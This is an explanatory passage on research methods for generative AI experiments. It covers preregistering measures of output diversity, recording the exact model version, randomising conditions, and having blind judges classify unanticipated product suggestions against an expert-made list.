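If a researcher measures diversity in five ways and reports only the one that shows a fall, the result is weak evidence. Preregistration, or publishing the plan before collecting the data, prevents this. The plan should name the main comparison, the number of cases, the example sets, the measures and the rule for discarding faulty responses. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) treats diversity as something no single measure captures, and specifies a set of measures beforehand.

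The plan should also give the exact version of the model, because results can change completely from one model to another. Yang and Fan found almost no correlation between the effects of the same skills on different models. On one project, a database skill raised Claude Sonnet 4's score by 33 points and lowered the scores of two other models by 22. Noise in the individual scores would weaken this correlation, but a developer who upgrades the model should still repeat the test. Running all the conditions over the same days, in random order, keeps an unannounced update from affecting only one of them.

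Researchers can preregister a procedure for identifying unanticipated responses, since they can't list the responses themselves in advance without anticipating them. Before the experiment, people who know the market could list every kind of product they would expect a model to suggest for commuters. Two judges who don't know which condition produced each response would then compare the responses with that list. A response would count as unanticipated if both judges found that it fit no kind on the list and potential customers considered it useful.

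The list of anticipated responses should not come from the model's own zero-shot responses, although that would be cheaper. Carichon and colleagues measured novelty against ideas from plain prompts, which suited their comparison of creativity methods. In a test of the effect of examples, that baseline would favour the prompts with examples. New zero-shot responses would tend to resemble the earlier ones on the list, while a prompt with three storage ideas as examples could lead the model to suggest ordinary storage products that look unanticipated only because they are not on the list.
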